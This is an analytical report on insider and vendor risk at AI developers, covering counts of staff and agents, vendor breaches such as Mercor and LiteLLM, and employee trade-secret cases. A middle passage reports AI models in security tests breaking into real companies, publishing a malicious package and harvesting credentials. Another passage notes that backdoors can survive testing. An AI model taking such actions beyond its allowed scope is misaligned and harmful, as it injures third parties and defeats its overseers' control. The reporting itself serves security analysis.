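The number of models matters because copies of a model share its flaws. If each of 30,000 copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misconduct a year, an incident would be practically certain under the simple formula for independent people. If the only danger were a flaw that affected every copy and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, the chance of an incident would be 0.1 per cent, but an incident could involve all 30,000 copies. The real risk lies between these extremes, since the copies have the same weights but different tasks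 and permissions.

Vetting has to cover both models and accounts. A developer can test a model once and apply the result to every copy, but it must review each account's permissions separately. If it replaces the model behind an account with a newer version, the earlier test no longer applies, but the account list stays the same. The developer can use the platform's logs to count the agents it runs itself, but it may not know about agents that a vendor's engineer runs on the vendor's computers with the developer's credentials.

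### Whether an agent is an insider or a tool

Pistillo and colleagues treat a model with privileged access as an insider risk because, like a person, it could misuse that access or make a harmful mistake. They also argue that a model trained on an organisation's private data may retain some of it, as a former employee does, and that cancelling an account wouldn't remove what the model had learned. Models could pose a greater risk than people with the same access, they add, because insider programmes already screen and monitor people but may not cover models. Their memo concerns government agencies that deploy AI, but the same gap could exist at a developer. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, offers a monitoring tool, so it may benefit if organisations follow the memo's recommendation to monitor models continuously.

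The main objection to calling a model an insider is that it is a tool of whoever deploys it. If an engineer runs a program that deletes the wrong database, a security team investigates the engineer and the people who approved the program. Definitions such as CISA's already cover unintentional harm, so the engineer can be the insider even when the program malfunctions. Calling the model an insider might also give the people who deployed it an excuse. Courts and regulators can take action against a company. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro.

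The argument that models are tools is convincing about responsibility, because a model can't pay compensation or lose a job. It is a weaker reason to leave models out of a security count. An employee who starts an agent may not know that it can reach another team's files, or foresee that it might do something nobody requested. If the records list only people, the security team could miss both the agent's access and what it does.

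Responsibility is easiest to assign when a developer runs its own model, because the same company trained it, set its permissions and gave it the task. At a government agency, one company may have trained the model while another connected it to the agency's files. Each could reasonably blame the other unless their contracts specify who must test the model and who must limit its access.

A developer can count agents without deciding whether to call them "insiders". It needs a named owner for each account, a team responsible for testing each model, and a record of who started each run. As the number of agents grows, owners may oversee them in name only. Anthropic has roughly 3,000 technical staff, so 30,000 agents would average ten per person, and an owner with ten agents working at once can't watch everything they do.

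## Incidents that came through vendors and contractors

A vendor can expose a developer's secrets even when the developer's own accounts are secure. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to several rival developers. Information from that breach reportedly helped a different group use a restricted Anthropic model about two weeks later.

### How hackers got into Mercor

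The attack began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The hackers compromised it on 19 March, according to a chronology by the monitoring company Datadog in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. LiteLLM, a free program that lets applications send requests to AI models from many companies, used Trivy to check its releases. The hackers apparently stole the credentials of someone who could publish new versions of LiteLLM.

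On 24 March they used those credentials to put two altered versions on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. The altered versions sent the hackers passwords, login keys and cloud credentials from any computer that ran them.

A company could install one of these versions without anyone choosing to. Many systems automatically fetch the newest release of a program, and some fetch LiteLLM only because another program depends on it. Companies that had set their systems to use an older release were safe.

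Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it sent to affected workers on 25 June, confirmed that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The access lasted for days, although the altered software was available for less than an hour. A stolen credential works until someone cancels it, which is why LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. Mercor says it detected and blocked the intruder quickly, but its notice doesn't give the date of detection.

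Some reports, including The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), date the altered versions to 27 March, but LiteLLM's account and Mercor's notice both support 24 March. According to Datadog's chronology, the same hackers moved on to another software package, Telnyx, on 27 March, which may explain the mistake.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

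Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the gang had published samples, which appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest the gang had some of Mercor's data but don't show how much. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though security researchers think the gang works with TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack.

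The Next Web breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It also presents the total as Mercor's own finding. But Mercor gave no volume in either of its June statements, so the figure is best treated as the gang's claim. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, because a larger theft frightens the victim and attracts buyers.

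| | Claim | What Mercor or an official record gives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | About four terabytes, according to Lapsus$ | Mercor confirms a download but gives no volume |
| People affected | More than 40,000, according to the first lawsuit | 21,677, according to the State of Indiana |
| Customers' information | Training methods may have leaked, according to press reports | "Very limited" impact, according to Mercor |

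The first class action was filed on 1 April, long before Mercor had finished its investigation, so its figure of more than 40,000 was probably an estimate. The later figure of 21,677 people affected, 238 of them in Indiana, comes from the State of Indiana's list of breach notifications. The list doesn't show whether the total covers only the United States. The two figures may also measure different things, since the lawsuit concerned people whose data the breach may have exposed, while a company notifies people whose data it has found in the stolen files.

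In its closing account of the incident, Mercor (2026) described the people affected as "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Choosing such a large group for comparison makes the breach look much smaller. If the Indiana total of 21,677 people is complete, they are about 0.4 per cent of the experts, but they would equal about 72 per cent of the roughly 30,000 contractors the company hired in 2025. The second comparison is also rough, because the stolen files may cover applicants and people hired in other years.

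The lawsuits against Mercor, at least seven by 23 April, are about more than the theft. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and trained AI models on recorded job interviews, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If the claims are true, Mercor held more information about its workers than the work required, so there was more to steal.

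### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI opened an inquiry but continued its current projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. The developers were less worried about the personal data than about their training methods, such as how they choose data and what they tell workers to look for. Several of them used Mercor at the same time, so one intruder could have taken several rivals' methods.

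Mercor explains the limited effect on customers by saying that many of them have data workers log in to the customer's own platform. This is plausible, and a good reason for a developer to work that way. But Mercor gave its detailed findings only to the customers concerned, so outsiders can't check them. The volume of data is also a poor measure of the damage, because a few pages on how a developer selects its training data could be more useful to a rival than terabytes of interview recordings.

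Mercor wrote on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That seems inconsistent with Meta's pause, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, an undated article that quotes the June findings, reports that Meta has since ended the relationship.

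### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had also been using the model.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor.

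The evidence that the group could use the model is fairly strong, because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The claim that the group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, as reported, is less well supported, because it probably depends on its members' word. The timing fits the claimed link to Mercor, since the intruder's access there ended eight days before the announcement, but no independent evidence of the link seems to be public.

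Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the company had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Anthropic did not name the vendor and doesn't appear to have published the result of its inquiry.

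Accounts differ on when the group gained access. Jungco first dates it to days after the limited release, but later cites the Guardian for the day of the announcement, 7 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, also gives the day of the announcement, so 7 April is better supported. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

If the report is right, the group needed a working account and the model's location, and only the account was under anyone's control. Suppose 500 people have accounts in a vendor's environment and the developer tells 40 of them where to find a new model. If all 500 accounts work at that location, the model's access perimeter includes all 500 people and anyone they share an account with, even though the developer's list of authorised users has only 40 names. Whether Anthropic's vendor had this exact fault is not public.

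David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so a leak was nearly inevitable. His reasoning follows the simple model of insider risk from an earlier section. If 2,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in a given year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 86 per cent. At the rate Grimes derived from the FBI case, it would be 39 per cent, so a leak is nearly inevitable only if the risk per person is high.

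In the reported leak, the group got in through a contractor's access to a vendor's environment. None of the accounts suggests that anyone at the 40 companies took part. A complete list of everyone at those companies would have left out the contractor whose access was used.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of real companies during security tests. It had worked on the tests with Irregular, an outside firm. In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had instructed the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open.

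Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. As Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of real data.
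- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and the credentials it collected gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real.

The models had the access because of how people at two companies had set up the tests. No employee, contractor or data worker used their own access to attack the companies that were breached. Techlusive's *Claude AI breached three companies during internal testing, says Anthropic* (2026) describes the cause as a mix-up between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither article explains what each had expected the other to do, but a simple check by either company that the internet was unreachable would probably have exposed the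 error.

Responsibility extended beyond whoever left the connection open. The test models ran without the extra monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic applies to its public models, and Anthropic said these would probably have prevented the behaviour. Running without them is reasonable in a sealed test, since the purpose is to find out what a model can do, but the seal then has to work. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular began its own investigation, and METR agreed to review the incidents.

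Anthropic's statement is a sensible rule for developers. A vendor can test its own equipment, but only the developer decides whether to connect that equipment to a capable model with the model's safeguards off.

The incidents were also hard to find because they occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's full review in July still missed a fourth incident, which the company announced on 9 September, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it too involved a model's unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

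By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the same outside partner built all four evaluations that reached the internet. Irregular was the partner in the first three cases, so it was presumably the partner in the fourth. Having one partner in all four cases points to a fault in a shared set-up more than to four separate accidents.

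### Other incidents involving vendors

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had gained access to some of its sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), Anthropic cut off their access and disabled the software the same day, and the outsiders did not get into customers' messages, source code or model weights.

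A news-summary site gives more detail, though it relies on a single source. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the outsiders were researchers at a company called Cathedral, whose AI agent found a way in within 12 hours. They could see meeting notes, messages and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. A foreign intelligence service could use the pay and job-offer details to choose whom to recruit.

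LiteLLM suffered a second attack the same month. In May its developers had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but did not cancel the key, and about five months later an attacker used it to take control of LiteLLM's code (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Users downloaded the resulting malicious version about 49,000 times in two hours. Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

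Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's systems may download the same program hundreds of times. An August estimate, made before this second attack, is closer to a count of victims. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

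In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages about its work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company whose software it used to analyse visits to its developer website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

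### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had the access | Whose staff list they were on | What they reached | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, March 2026 | Hackers with stolen credentials | Nobody's | Workers' personal data, possibly customers' methods | Mercor, by its own account |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor and other members of a chat group | The contractor's employer's; the others unknown | A restricted model, which they could query | Bloomberg was first to report it |
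| Tests with Irregular, 2026 | AI models | Nobody's | Real companies' systems, credentials and data | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's business software, October 2026 | Outside researchers and their AI agent | Cathedral's | Sales, personnel and IT data | Cathedral, and in part Anthropic |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Anyone with a link | No list existed | Clients' project documents | Business Insider |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | A hacker | Nobody's | Contact details of OpenAI's customers | Mixpanel |

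None of the people or models in the table would have been on the payroll of the developer whose information or model was involved. A list of the developer's employees and every vendor's staff would have included only one of them, the contractor in the Mythos case.

### Whether a better count would have helped

A complete count would have helped most in the Mythos case. If Anthropic had a current list of the accounts allowed to use the model, it could have compared that list with the accounts sending requests. An unlisted account would have been a warning on the first day. If the group had used an account with permission, only a check of how the account was being used would have exposed the group.

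Narrower permissions would have been better still. If the vendor's environment had checked each account's right to use each model, knowing the location would not have helped anyone without that right. This protection also works when the list of people is wrong, because anyone missing from it can't get in.

Counting people would not have stopped the Mercor breach, because the hackers did not need any of Mercor's workers. Removing the intruder's access faster mattered more. The intruder had access for six days after the altered software was installed. If Mercor had cancelled the stolen credentials on the first day, anything downloaded after the first few hours might have stayed safe. Pinning LiteLLM to an older version would have prevented this route altogether. A count was useful only afterwards, when Mercor had to work out whom to notify, which took until late June.

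The second LiteLLM attack is the clearest case for faster removal, because LiteLLM's developers knew in May that the key had leaked. They deleted the published file but did not cancel the key, so the key still worked in copies that other people had already made. Cancelling it would have made every copy harmless.

The tests with Irregular lacked a list of the places a model could connect to, with the name of someone responsible for checking it. The October incident at Anthropic is similar. A proper account of the access perimeter would include business software with permission to read personnel files, which an employee list would leave out. With that account, Anthropic could have asked whether the software needed so much access. Its quick response probably limited what the researchers could see, although they had already found a way in.

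Nobody could have counted the readers of Scale AI's files unless the company first restricted access, because the links worked for anyone and there was no list of users. In the Mixpanel incident, the simplest protection would have been for OpenAI to send Mixpanel less information, since a company can analyse visits to a website without knowing visitors' names.

In most of these cases, narrower permissions or faster removal of access would have helped more than a longer list of people. The main counterargument is that a company can't narrow permissions it doesn't know about, such as those of the 50,000 vendor workers who used Anthropic's models without its bioweapon classifiers. Counting who and what can reach each system is therefore worth doing first, provided the company uses the count to remove access.

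### Incidents that stay hidden

These cases are public because people discovered and disclosed them. The Mythos group showed its access to journalists, Lapsus$ advertised stolen data in order to sell it, and Cathedral reported its own success. A spy who quietly copied a developer's instructions from a vendor would have done none of these things. Anthropic looked for the Irregular cases only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar one, and two of the three companies affected by the first incidents had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

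The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often vendors cause incidents, or to tell whether they cause more than employees do. It also can't be used to rank developers, since Anthropic appears often partly because it searched its records and published what it found.

Disclosure laws also skew the sample towards leaks of personal data. American states require companies to notify people whose sensitive personal data has leaked, so there is an official count of the Mercor workers affected. No comparable rule covers training methods. If a vendor loses a developer's labelling instructions, its contract may require it to tell the developer, but often neither company has to tell the public unless one of them is publicly traded and the loss is large enough to matter to its investors.

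## Incidents involving employees and former staff

Linwei Ding copied confidential files that Google had given him permission to read. He also had a Google badge and laptop, so any count of Google's employees would have included him. His case is unusually well documented because it went to trial.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped graphics processors run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential information about the centres' hardware and software. A jury later convicted him of stealing trade secrets in all seven categories listed in the indictment.

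Google logged file transfers out of its network. But Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, and Google discovered them on about 29 December 2023, more than 19 months after the first.

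Google had nearly discovered the earlier uploads at the start of December. On 2 December Ding, who was then in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and the company noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched its records of his past activity, where it found the earlier uploads. The company apparently had no reason to search those records for them before then.

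Google's badge records also wrongly placed Ding in the office on three days in December when he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge at the entrance to his building. Google found out by watching footage from the entrance. A company that uses badge records to count the people who can enter a building has the same problem, because the records show only where badges were scanned.

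Reports differ on how much he took, partly because they use different units. The indictment alleges that he took more than 1,000 files. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, and prosecutors identified 105 documents as trade secrets. Those documents described Google's chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. None of the charges concerned model weights.

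### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, by which time he had already copied most of the files.

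On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he had done. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

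Google lost the same documents whether Ding meant to help a government or himself, but the ruling affects any tally of state espionage against AI developers. A list that counted Ding as a convicted spy in February should now include him only for theft.

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that his lawyers also argued that Google had not taken the reasonable precautions trade-secret law requires, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The US Department of Justice had alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Both claims could be partly true, since the lawyers said "many" of the documents, not all.

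The verdict doesn't show that the lawyers' number was wrong. Google also had guards, confidentiality agreements, training and network monitoring, so the jury could have found its precautions reasonable even if a great many people could open the files. If the number was right, almost as many people could open them as worked for Alphabet.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

The allegations in *xAI v. Li* are similar, but no court has ruled on them. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of committing fraud, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement and violating California's computer-access law.

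xAI alleges that Li copied files to his own devices on 25 July, the day he completed a sale of company shares. Three days later he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that xAI discovered the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs. The complaint, as quoted in Sherwood News' *Musk's xAI sues former employee alleging theft of trade secrets*, also claims that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document and withheld accounts and credentials from the company's investigators.

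In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI (Reuters, *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI*, 2025). Such an order protects xAI while the case continues and is not a finding of theft. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it has none of xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for its rival at around the same time. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again, finally, in June. In the first ruling, which Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes, she wrote that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had transferred source code to their own devices. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so this isn't a finding against either engineer.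 She dismissed the case because xAI had alleged no facts to suggest that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used the code.

If xAI's dates are right, it noticed the incident after 17 days, when Li had been gone for two weeks. Google took 19 months to notice a similar one.

In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from a Google server before he left the company's self-driving car project, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced to 18 Months in Jail*. He later received a presidential pardon. Ding and Levandowski copied files while their logins still worked, and xAI says Li did too. Cancelling a login on an employee's last day does not protect files the employee has already copied.

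### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large models, and that the intern belonged to a commercial technology team, not to its AI Lab as reports had said.

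The following month, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public and to give a high estimate in court, so neither account is neutral. The size of the claim does suggest that the loss was more than trivial but much smaller than rumoured.

A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the company, so a system that watches for outgoing files, like Google's, could miss one. A developer would need to know who can change training code, data and shared model files. That group may differ from the people who can copy the weights, and it can include interns, whom some headcounts leave out.

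The intern's alleged interference disrupted training, which colleagues could notice, but a hidden backdoor might give them nothing to notice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a US intelligence agency's research programme on such backdoors. It reports that a backdoor can stay dormant through normal testing, that methods for finding one in the weights work much less well on large models, and that nobody can yet remove one with certainty. There seems to be no public case of an employee planting a backdoor in a commercial AI model.

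### When the person hired is not the person working

North Korean operatives who take remote IT jobs under false identities send much of their pay to their government. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it switched on and connected. The worker controls it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet address. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

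In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff in security, reported in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who was using a stolen identity. It had hired the engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, a background check and calls to referees. The background check found nothing because the identity belonged to a real American. When the engineer's new laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software. KnowBe4's security team cut it off within about 25 minutes, and the company said it had lost no data.

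AI developers hire software engineers and send them laptops, as KnowBe4 did. KnowBe4 is not an AI developer, though, so its case doesn't show that one has hired a North Korean worker. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers, including some who couldn't otherwise write basic code, had used Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work. The schemes have continued, and Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), published at the start of November, lists new enforcement against them.

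In these cases the headcount is correct, but the employee is listed under someone else's name. One payroll entry can involve an American who knows nothing about the job, an accomplice who keeps the laptop, and a worker abroad who may share the login with colleagues. Data workers' rented accounts are similar, but an employee usually has more access. Asking new employees to collect the laptop in person and show identity documents would make the fraud much harder. An accomplice could still present forged documents, and a company that hires in many countries may find the rule expensive.

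A worker may still harm a company after being dismissed. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it unless the employers paid.

### How access should end

Deleting a leaver's main account is the easy part. The table lists what else a developer has to deal with.

| What the person may have | What the developer should do | What often remains |
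|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Disable the main login and end any open sessions | Accounts on vendors' platforms that don't use the main login |
| Keys for software | Cancel each key and issue a new one | Keys that nobody recorded |
| Devices | Collect them, and lock any that the person keeps | Personal phones and computers |
| Shared passwords | Change them for the whole team | Passwords that the team forgot the person knew |
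| Copied files | Search past transfers and demand the files back | Copies that the search doesn't find |

Ding gave ten days' notice, and Google cut off his access on the third day only because it had heard about the conference. A developer could end access to its most sensitive systems as soon as anyone resigns, and let the person finish other work. Some people would then copy files before resigning, as xAI says Li did, so the developer also needs to check their earlier activity.

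Ding's case suggests that the check should go back much further than 90 days. His main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a search of his last 90 days would have found only the 2 December upload, which Google already knew about.

A signed promise to delete files is weak protection. The US Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement that he had deleted everything. The files were already in his personal account, so closing his work account on 8 December wouldn't have stopped him. People can also keep files without planning to use them. When Scale AI sued a former employee in September 2025 over more than 100 documents, his new employer, Mercor, said that he had told it about old documents in a personal online drive and that it had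 not opened the drive.

Keys are easy to overlook because software uses them, and they keep working when nobody is logged in. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key in code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The key gave access to private and unreleased versions of xAI's Grok models. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team. This is the closest public example of a stale credential at a frontier developer, though the employee may not have left the company. LiteLLM's developers also failed to cancel their exposed key.

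No procedure can remove what a person remembers. Confidentiality agreements forbid former staff to reveal secrets, but they don't stop them from using general skill and experience, and the difference between the secrets and the skill is often unclear. California doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. In her final ruling against xAI, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin warned against exposing employers to lawsuits whenever they "inquire about a candidate's past work".

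British law gives employers more room to restrict where departing staff work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had stopped some UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. The delay gives their knowledge time to become outdated, but a year is a long time in an AI researcher's career, and some of the people kept idle may have no intention of revealing anything.

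It is also hard to prove that a rival has used a secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 dispute in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused two former managers of copying its code and starting a competitor. WeRide couldn't compare the two companies' code at that stage, so the court relied on indirect evidence, including an expert's argument that the competitor could not have developed its system independently. If an engineer had remembered a training method rather than copying it, there might be no copied file to prompt an inquiry.

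### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

None of these people is known to have taken a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have become public since. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 could reportedly query the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights.

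Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks apparently involved copies that the developers had shared deliberately, so whether they count as theft depends on the definition. Both are still relevant to estimates of how often weights leak, and a list of Mistral's own staff would not include the person who leaked its model.

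The lack of confirmed thefts of weights is mildly reassuring. Weights are harder to copy than the documents Ding took because they are much larger, especially if the developer limits how fast data can leave its systems. But copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft, and neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to announce one. Google took 19 months to find that Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files to an account on its own cloud service.

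### What a count would have changed

A complete list of staff would not have stopped Ding or Levandowski, because both would have been on it. The same is true of Li and the ByteDance intern, if the companies' accounts are right. These cases are a good argument against treating a more accurate headcount as a security measure in itself. They don't show that employees are more dangerous than vendors' staff. A developer has better logs on its own employees and more reason to sue them, so incidents involving employees are more likely to become known.

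A company can use a count of people to decide where to direct its vetting, monitoring and removal of access. Suppose an analyst needs two hours a month to review one person's file transfers. At a hypothetical company where 35 people can read the model weights, reviewing those people would take 70 hours a month, less than half of one analyst's time. Reviewing 160,000 people would take 320,000 hours a month and require about 2,000 full-time analysts. Software can do much of the work, but people still have to investigate its alerts, and a larger group produces more of them.

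Counting how many people could open each type of document might also have reduced what Ding was able to copy. He worked on software for graphics processors, but some of the secrets he stole were design details of a different kind of chip, which Google makes itself. According to the indictment, he was authorised to see information about the hardware, so he may have needed some of it. But if 160,000 people could open the documents, a reviewer could have asked how many of them had a reason to.

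Counting helps most directly with people who have left. If the invented company compared its list of leavers with its active accounts, it would quickly find any that are still in the names of the five former staff with access. It would take longer to find any shared passwords or unrecorded keys they still have.

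## How intelligence agencies and pathogen laboratories count people with access

Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must tell the US government when someone's access ends, and US officials must count the people who hold security clearances. Both systems are much older than the AI industry's, but they still miss some people. No American law specifically requires an AI developer to check its active accounts against a list of people who have left.

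### Counting security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. A person who passes the checks is eligible for access, but is "in access" only after a briefing that admits them to classified information. Even then they may see only what their job requires, so the number of people in access does not measure how many can see any particular document.

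US officials had no full count of people with security clearances until 2010. John Fitzpatrick of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system, told a House hearing that officials could check whether any one person had a clearance. But they couldn't easily produce a total, the Federation of American Scientists reported, because the databases weren't designed for counting. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had estimated that 2.4 million people held clearances, leaving out some intelligence staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, that estimate was little more than half the true number.

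The first official total for 2010, 4.2 million people, was also too low because it counted only those who had access. Officials raised it to 4.7 million once they included everyone eligible for access, according to Security Magazine (2012).

The law, as published by FindLaw, requires a report to Congress every year. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) noted that ODNI had released no report since the one for 2019. The 2019 report still appears to be the latest public count for the whole government. The table uses that report, ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which combined three databases and removed duplicates.

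| 1 October 2019 | Eligible | In access | Share of eligible people in access |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Government staff, including the military | 2,897,172 | 1,695,749 | 59% |
| Contractors | 1,030,280 | 944,974 | 92% |
| Other, mostly of unrecorded type | 316,485 | 309,033 | 98% |
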